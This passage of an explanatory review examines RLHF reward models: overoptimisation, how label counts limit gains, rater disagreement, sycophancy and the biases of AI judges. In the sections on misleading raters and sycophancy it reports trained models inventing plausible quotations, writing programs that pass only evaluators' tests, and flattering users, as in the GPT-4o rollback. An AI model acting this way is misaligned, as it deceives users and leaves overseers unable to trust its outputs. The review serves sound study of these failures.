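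Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a curve of the form $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ fitted about equally well. The data therefore show a peak but do not determine the curve's exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss depending only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each labelled pair. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, where one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. A policy that gives A and B 50% each meets this condition, but so does one that gives them 0.1% each and C the remaining 99.8%, however bad C is. In a small simulation with a single labelled pair, all three methods shifted substantial probability to responses outside the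 data.

Length accounts for part of the decline. When the researchers added a length correction to DPO, the curve changed shape, but overoptimisation remained and may have got worse. They also could not detect the decline from ordinary training statistics. Among models of the same size, accuracy in ranking the labelled pairs had no clear relation to summary quality.

### How much more labels improve a reward model

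Collecting more labels improves a reward model only gradually. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues varied the number of human comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000 and found that each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times as many labels added a little over three points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, was approaching the accuracy of a single human labeller.

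The gain from doubling the data varies a good deal between datasets. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of several sizes on four public datasets. The largest gains came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7 points. On every dataset, larger reward models gained less from a doubling than smaller ones. Shen and colleagues also point out that the developers of Llama 2 still saw improvement at 2.9 million comparisons, so gains don't necessarily stop at the scale of the early experiments.

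These figures measure accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models covering chat, reasoning and safety, more data often didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, 10,000 labels from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. If a reward model fails at a particular task, labels relevant to that task will probably help more than a larger general collection.

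A reward model may learn almost nothing from a very small dataset. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training repeatedly on the same labels didn't help either. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

Random mistakes in the labels usually reduce a reward model's accuracy only modestly. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, the reward models usually kept more than 90% of their accuracy, although one kept only 79%. The reversals mainly made the models less confident. If people prefer A to B in 95% of cases and 30% of the labels are reversed at random, 68% of the labels still favour A. A reward model can learn from these labels to rank A above B, but the difference between their scores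 will be much smaller.

### The square root of a logarithm

Reward model accuracy is only an indirect measure, because a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked instead how much gold reward a given number of labels can deliver. Gao and colleagues had varied the number of labels too, but had found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

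$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. With few labels, extra optimisation is useless, and with a tight KL limit, extra labels are.

The formula comes from a simplified model of preference training. There is a large pool of possible responses, and the quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool suitable as answers. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain over the reference policy is then at most

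$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\; \log(1+2pM)\big)}$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. The one on $K$ starts from the fact that the reference policy chooses without regard to quality, so the quality of its responses follows the original normal distribution. To do better, the new policy has to shift probability towards the upper tail, and this costs KL divergence. A standard inequality ties the gain to the cost. For every positive number $t$,

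$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A KL divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a gain of four requires a divergence of at least 8. This limit would apply even if the developer knew the exact quality of every response.

$M$ comparisons limit the improvement because they can involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the developer can only expect it to be average. At most about $2pM$ of the compared responses are suitable, and even if the labels revealed a perfect ranking, the policy could do no better than pick the best of these. The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly with the number of draws, because the upper tail is thin. The best of 100 is on average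 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9. This slow growth produces the square root of the logarithm in the limit.

Random errors in the labels don't change the limit. Aouad and colleagues also describe a way of choosing comparisons that comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when there is plenty of data, so the limit isn't much too pessimistic under the model's assumptions.

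If a developer goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.63 to 3.72, so a thousand times as many labels raise the achievable gain by only 41%. Doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take $1{,}000^4$ comparisons, or a trillion.

The formula also implies that the KL limit should grow in step with $\log M$, so ten times as many labels justify raising it by only about 2.3. For best-of-N, this means choosing among about ten times as many responses. A developer who optimises past this limit is relying on distinctions that the labels can't support.

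### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in an updated version of the gold-model experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from them. For each of 1,000 prompts taken from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the researchers generated 600 responses and grouped them into 300 pairs. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. Each trained reward model then chose among N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward it achieved at any N.

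They also tried tilting, which reweights the same 8,192 responses by the exponential of their scores. This approximates the policy that ideal KL-penalised training would produce. The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold reward each of four formulas explains when fitted to ten reward models.

| Reward model, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-N | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
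| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4B, noiseless, tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but it is much weaker evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm. Statistical tests favour the square root of the logarithm for the two larger reward models when the labels are noiseless. For the smallest model, the experiment can't distinguish the two, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fits very slightly better.

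The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they barely differ over this range. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons is about nine doublings. Under the plain logarithm every doubling adds the same amount, and under the square root the last one still adds about three quarters as much as the first. The choice between them hardly matters for a developer planning the next purchase of labels, but it would matter for a forecast over many more doublings.

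Several features of the experiment limit what it can establish:

- The gold reward is a model's score. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things still to test.
- The researchers fixed the comparisons in advance, so the results don't cover labels collected on the outputs of an improving policy.
- Both methods select or reweight responses from a fixed policy. Neither updates the policy's weights.
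- The researchers found the best N by looking at the gold reward. A developer can't see that reward and would probably stop too early or too late.

Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so more labels also meant more prompts, and the smallest dataset covered only two. The curve therefore reflects both extra labels and extra variety. It might look different if each of 300,000 prompts contributed a single pair.

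The experiment also differs from the proof. A response that no comparison included counts as average in the proof, but the experiment's reward models had learned something general about quality, so they could usefully score new responses to new prompts. The gold scores weren't exactly normally distributed either. The good fit is therefore an empirical finding that the theory suggested, and nobody has shown that it must continue to hold at larger scales.

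### Fresh labels, ensembles and pessimistic scores

Developers can also fight overoptimisation by labelling responses from the current policy and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

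The last term is the benefit of the fresh labels. It offsets part of the damage that β describes but none of the losses in α. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which can't be true for long. If they did, $k$ rounds would multiply the peak gain by $k$, without any upper limit.

One reason later rounds achieve less may be that better and worse responses become harder to tell apart as the responses improve. In Bai and colleagues' data, the final reward model predicted 74% of human choices between responses from the early models, 70% between responses selected with best-of-N, and 67% between responses from the updated policies.

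Bai and colleagues found that fresh labels still helped. They compared two policies whose reward models had each learned from about 44,000 human comparisons. One dataset contained only responses from the early models, while the other was an even mixture of responses from the early models, best-of-N sampling and updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Since the datasets were the same size, the benefit came from which responses people had labelled. However, trained policies write less varied responses, which makes the next batch of labels less informative, so the researchers collected responses from several versions of the policy at once.

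Other remedies use the existing labels more cautiously. A developer can train an ensemble, which is a group of reward models that differ in, for example, their random starting values. Pessimistic scoring lowers the reward wherever the estimate is uncertain, for instance by taking the lowest score in the ensemble. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary response 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and a strange one 4.0, 3.5 and −1.5. The strange response scores higher under the first model alone, and both responses average 2.0. Their lowest scores are 1.9 and −1.5, so a developer using pessimistic scoring would choose the ordinary response.

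Aouad and colleagues count both approaches among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. They also cite a theoretical result that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided that the data cover the relevant responses well enough. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom they also cite, state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This is to be expected when all the reward models learn from the same labels. If the labels consistently favour flattering answers, every model in the ensemble will score flattery highly, and there will be no disagreement to reveal the error. A drawback of pessimism is that it penalises good responses that happen to be unusual.

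The limit on $M$ applies to any use of the labels, including an ensemble or a pessimistic score. These remedies can bring a developer closer to the limit, but they can't raise it. Fresh labels may raise it, because real responses aren't independent draws from a pool. A policy that has learned to write good responses is more likely to write even better ones, which people can then compare. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work.

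### Why the source of the labels matters little here

The rise and later decline appear with both human and AI labels. The gold-model experiments count as AI feedback because a model supplied every label, while Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues used human labels. In both cases, the policy exploits the difference between the reward model and the source of its labels.

Whether labels come from humans or AI affects how many a developer can afford. At Lee and colleagues' prices, the money for 100,000 human labels would buy about eleven times as many AI labels. Under the square-root formula, the larger number raises the achievable gain by only 10%, with optimisation adjusted to match.

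A small systematic error can cancel this advantage. Suppose that people's labels reflect true quality apart from random error, and that the AI judge's standard correlates with true quality. If both follow a normal distribution, the true gain equals the gain by the judge's standard multiplied by the correlation. Having eleven times as many labels then outweighs the judge's systematic error only if the correlation is above about 0.91. The calculation is rough because human labels also have systematic errors, but it shows why a low price per label is a weaker argument for AI feedback than it seems.

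Direct RLAIF has no reward model, but the AI judge's scores still differ from people's judgements, and a policy can exploit that difference in the same way.

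## What limits the judgement of human raters

Human labels can be wrong, unlike the labels in a gold-model experiment, which are correct by definition. Two people who compare the same responses typically disagree on a quarter to a third of pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which averages out over many labels, and some comes from lasting differences in what people want, which a single reward can't satisfy. Even when raters all agree, they can be wrong, and a policy may learn to make the mistakes that most of them miss.

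### How often raters agree

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first attempts to train a language model on human preferences, the researchers agreed with their hired labellers on only 46% of summarisation tasks, where guessing would have given 25%. Stiennon and colleagues then trained their labellers more closely. These labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time when choosing between two summaries, where guessing would have given 50%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports almost the same rate, 72.6%, for the labellers who produced its training data. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

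Agreement has not risen much since. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, reports 67% agreement overall, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human agreement approached 80%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on 56% of pairs. These papers calculate agreement differently, so small gaps between their figures mean little.

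How often raters agree depends on the pairs they compare as well as on the raters. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. One hard pair summarised a Reddit post by a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 and who dreaded crying in front of her future mother-in-law while shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary covered more of the post but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The second was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and giving offence. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. The instructions left the labellers to weigh accuracy against coverage, so careful labellers could choose either one.

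People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between two people would remain even if their tastes were identical.

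### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose that two raters agree on 73% of pairs. For each pair, there is a response that most people would choose if everyone voted. If each rater independently picks that response with probability $a$, two raters agree when both pick it or both miss it:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73$$

This gives $a = 0.84$, so each rater agrees with the majority on about 84% of pairs. Even a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match only about 84% of individual labels.

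The ceiling is 84% if every pair is equally contentious. At the other extreme, everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and opinion splits evenly on the remaining 54%. Two raters still agree 73% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is also 73%. Real data must lie between these cases, so with an agreement rate of 73%, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

Researchers sometimes treat the rate at which raters agree as the upper limit on a scorer's accuracy. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts compare each pair of long research reports and measured 71.4% agreement, which they call a "practical upper bound". The agreement rate is the limit only if all the disagreements fall on pairs where experts are evenly split. If every pair is equally contentious, a perfect scorer would match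 the majority vote of three experts on 92% of pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model did exceed the agreement rate, matching the majority's view of which argument was more persuasive 72% of the time, although two people agreed on only 56% of pairs.

A ceiling on measured accuracy does not by itself limit the policy. A 16% error rate, like the labels that Shen and colleagues reversed at random, shrinks the gap between two scores but doesn't change their order. Stiennon and colleagues' data can be used to check whether real disagreement behaves like random error. Single labels agreed with the researchers' choices 72% of the time. If labellers and researchers erred independently around a common majority view, the majority of three labels should have agreed with the researchers about 78% of the time, and the measured figure was 77%. If the disagreement had come entirely from pairs on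 which opinion was evenly split, three labels would have done no better than one.

Reward models seem to do the same averaging across pairs. Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons in the data for their helpful and harmless assistant. Their largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence labels made their reward models less accurate, and that dropping the labellers with the poorest agreement didn't help. Low agreement is therefore a reason to collect more labels, as long as the raters are trying to judge the same thing.

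### Disagreement that isn't error

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets that keep each rater's individual choice. Raters disagreed on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, not counting disagreements in which every rater saw a tie or a slight difference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the reasons for disagreement, and often found more than one per pair.

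Length was the most common cause of disagreement between raters, playing a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when a prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Formatting, vague prompts and literary taste accounted for many other cases. Errors in a response played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

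More labels don't settle such a question. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a short answer, 40% prefer a medium-length one, and every rater is perfectly consistent. With enough labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model accurately learns that the short answer has a 60% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. KL-penalised training can then exaggerate this preference. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the short answer by $e^{\log(1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The policy then writes the short answer 98% of the time, and the 40% who prefer the medium-length one almost never get it.

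When 60% of people prefer one answer to a prompt and 40% prefer another, a policy that knows nothing about the user can give at most 60% of them their first choice. A team that tracked only the win rate would see it plateau, and more labels would make the estimate of the split more precise.

Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, which makes the loss worse by removing the minority's choices from the data. But keeping all the labels isn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on every MultiPref label instead of the majority's, the models' average confidence on pairs that raters agreed about fell from 79% to 67%, and the models still barely distinguished these pairs from contested ones. A reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings scored responses an average of 1.57 points apart on pairs with high agreement, and still scored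 them 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

### How one reward combines two groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count when its input lacks something that affects people's choices. The Borda count, a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels and pairs drawn evenly from all the responses.

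Add a long answer to the example. The 60% rank the answers short, medium, long. The 40% rank them medium, long, short.

| Response | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer now gets the highest reward, although 60% of people still prefer the short one. Adding the long answer to the pool changed the winner, even though the long answer is nobody's favourite. A compromise may be a good outcome here, but nobody chose it deliberately. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the majority falsely labelled the long answer better than the medium one, the medium answer's average would drop to 40% and the short answer, their favourite, would win.

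A comparison also records only which response someone prefers, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users have well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 60% of users each lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and the other 40% each gain ten. The average user gains 3.4 units, but 60% of the labels are against including it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out. The researchers prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

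### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. In the simplest version, it learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that someone prefers A to B becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread marks a response that some people would rate highly and others poorly. More data won't narrow the spread, because it measures disagreement and not uncertainty about the average.

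The developer can then penalise contested responses by optimising a low percentile of the distribution. A response with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1 has a first percentile of about −1.1. One with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2 has a first percentile of about 0.5, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's data, which has one set of labels for the more helpful response and another for the more harmless one. They hid which set each label came from. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses, one safe and the other a harmful response to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help), and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher.

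| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the table assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. Using the lower end of this distribution improved the results, but using the average score made them slightly worse. The method also detected missing information. In the mean-and-spread version, the text could explain 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture.

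The two "groups" in this experiment were two sets of instructions, and the researchers tested the reward models without using them to train a policy. Zhang and colleagues applied a related method to real disagreement between raters. Their distributional reward models were better than standard models at separating pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

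Avoiding contested responses is sensible for safety, but it works poorly for differences over length, where either choice would suit some people. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues instead give each group of raters its own reward model. They alternate between assigning raters to the model that best fits their choices and refitting each model to its raters, then train one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In the example above, that rule would favour the medium answer, which is everyone's first or second choice. They report that the minority's win rate improved by more than 33% over ordinary RLHF without a loss for the majority. However, they constructed the groups themselves and gave them clearly opposed tastes. Real raters may not fall into a few neat groups, and a single policy still can't give everyone their first choice unless it knows who is asking.

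### Mistakes that raters share

On questions with a right answer, people may agree and still be wrong. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have checked with one click. The resulting reward models had a similar weakness. In one test, a model strongly preferred a confident explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors over an honest "I don't know".

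*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when a policy trains on rewards with such weaknesses. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Human evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task, and paid bonuses for correct judgements.

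They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and compared evaluations from before and after training. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on the judgements of people who assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and another on votes from Arena. The last column of the table counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
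|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, the models became more convincing while their correctness hardly changed. On the first reading task, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

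Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent, and the quotations and statistics it invented looked plausible. Its programs became harder to read and tended to pass the few tests an evaluator would think to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

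Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more varied tests, so they hadn't become lazy. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result didn't depend on a few gullible people. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the model did become more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less. This points to the reward as the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

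The programming result is weaker evidence about human labels than it may seem, because the reward wasn't a human label. The researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because their evaluators relied on simple tests, and its results correlated with people's judgements almost as well as one person's judgements did with another's (0.59 against 0.63). In the reading task too, some of the flaws may have come from the reward models rather than the people whose judgements they had learned. The experiment does show that the policies' tricks also worked on people who had no part in the training.

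This differs from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, where a developer who checked the gold reward would see quality fall. In this case the developer asks people, and they report an improvement. Early stopping can't prevent the problem if the developer uses human approval to decide when to stop.

### Sycophancy

Raters share a preference for responses that agree with them, even when the material isn't difficult. Models trained on their approval learn sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

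Later work found the same preference in personal advice, where there is no answer key. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better and trusted it more. Ratings collected after such conversations would therefore reward sycophancy despite the harm it had done.

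Expert raters might correct for this, but it is hard to recognise consistently when a response agrees too much with the user. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts rated 60 responses on how far they soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but 0.40 for endorsement. With so few responses, the figure for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

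The best-known failure in a deployed system came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model that most ChatGPT users had. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

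The update had done well in automated evaluations, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, users' approval was part of both the reward and the evidence that training had worked. The case is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiment, because several things changed at once and OpenAI published no experiment that separated them.

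### Experts and more time

Hiring more expert raters does not necessarily produce more agreement. For *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI recruited many people who worked in the relevant occupations to compare deliverables such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. These raters spent over an hour on the average comparison but agreed only 71% of the time, about the same as Stiennon and colleagues' hired labellers. The 16 experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues, all with at least a master's degree, agreed no more often.

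Expertise may still be useful. Lv and colleagues filtered out reports with evident factual errors and kept the two best for each question, so only difficult comparisons remained. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders also considered style, layout and relevance, which competent professionals judge differently. Experts may make fewer shared mistakes without agreeing more often, and an agreement rate doesn't measure shared mistakes.

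More time seems to help when there is a right answer. Groups of three to five people produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task without a time limit, so people could answer the questions, but not reliably in three minutes while reading a persuasive argument for the wrong side. Discussion has an even larger effect on agreement. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, though some of this may be one person deferring to another.

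Both remedies are expensive. At an hour per comparison, 100,000 labels would take about 50 people a working year of 2,000 hours each. The obvious compromise is to have experts label a small sample, then use the correction methods described earlier to measure the errors of cheaper labels against it. These methods work the same way whether the cheaper labels come from an AI judge or a hurried person.

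### Help from AI critics

A model can also help people judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same reading questions as Wen and colleagues but did not let the human judges see the passage. Two models that had read it argued for opposite answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor the debate. Exposing the kind of fabricated evidence that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators would help the opposing model win the debate.

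In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write critiques of ChatGPT's programs. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

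These gains are large, but neither experiment shows that assisted labels would keep a policy from misleading raters throughout training. Wen and colleagues point out that few tests of assistance use errors that optimisation has made misleading. When they tried automatic detection, a method that had identified deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly did little better than guessing on their trained model. A critic that shares the rater's blind spots would also make the rater more confident but no more accurate, and when raters follow its advice, training moves part of the way from RLHF to RLAIF.

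### Whether a policy can surpass its raters

A policy can write better responses than its raters could, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose one in a hundred of its poems or proofs is better than anything the rater could write. If the rater can recognise that one, training can make responses of that quality typical. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred the trained assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers caution that this may not carry over to real tasks. In GDPval, in 2025, experts judged the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of cases, though the model's training probably involved much more than human preferences.

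A policy can be more reliable than any one of its raters, because a reward model averages out their independent mistakes. But averaging doesn't help with qualities that the raters can't perceive, and detecting a difference takes many more labels as it becomes harder to see. If people pick the better of two responses 84% of the time, about 9 labels are enough for the expected majority to be two standard errors above an even split. At 55% it takes 400 labels, and at 51% it takes 10,000.

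When raters are right less than half the time, collecting more labels per question makes the majority verdict less accurate. Wen and colleagues' evaluators chose the wrong answer 58.5% of the time after the model was trained on the first reading task. If every question were equally misleading and the evaluators erred independently, a majority vote of 15 evaluators would be right only about a quarter of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to prefer the wrong answers.

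## Errors of AI judges that more labels do not remove

AI judges make consistent mistakes too, and more labels from the same judge only repeat them. Some are easier to measure than human mistakes, because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times with one detail changed.

The early case for AI judges rested on their agreement with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed language models as a cheaper replacement for human ratings of chatbots. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024), the judges in that paper had 85% agreement with experts but didn't consistently preserve the ranking of the best models.

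A judge can agree with the correct answers on most questions and still rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A answers those 80% and another 5% correctly, so its true score is 85%. The judge marks the extra 5% as mistakes. It also marks A's real mistakes as correct, because it makes the same ones, so it gives A 95%. Model B is right on 95% of the questions, including all those the judge knows, but the judge gives it only 85%. More questions would only increase confidence in the reversed ranking.

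### Response order

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) gave eight judges the 419 comparisons in LLMBar, a deliberately tricky test, then repeated them with the responses in reverse order. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of pairs. Four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model changed theirs in 12% to 15%. More accurate judges were less sensitive to order, but all of them changed some verdicts.

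On the tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 judge kept its verdict in 93% of reversed pairs. Not all of the changes come from order, because the median judge repeats its own verdict only 96% of the time. If order reverses a fraction $b$ of verdicts and chance reverses a fraction $r$, a verdict stays the same when neither acts or both do:

$$(1-b)(1-r) + br$$

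With $r$ at 4%, a rate of 93% implies that order alone reverses only about 3% of verdicts.

Order bias is the easiest error to correct because the order of two responses doesn't affect which is better. A developer can detect the bias without any human labels and cancel it by averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, but the averaged label can understate a real preference. Suppose a judge without order bias would prefer A with a probability of 62%, and coming first adds 2 points to a response's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge then gives A 92% when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. The label still favors A but loses most of the information about how much better A is. Averaging the scores instead of the probabilities would recover the 62% in this simple case.

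### Length and formatting

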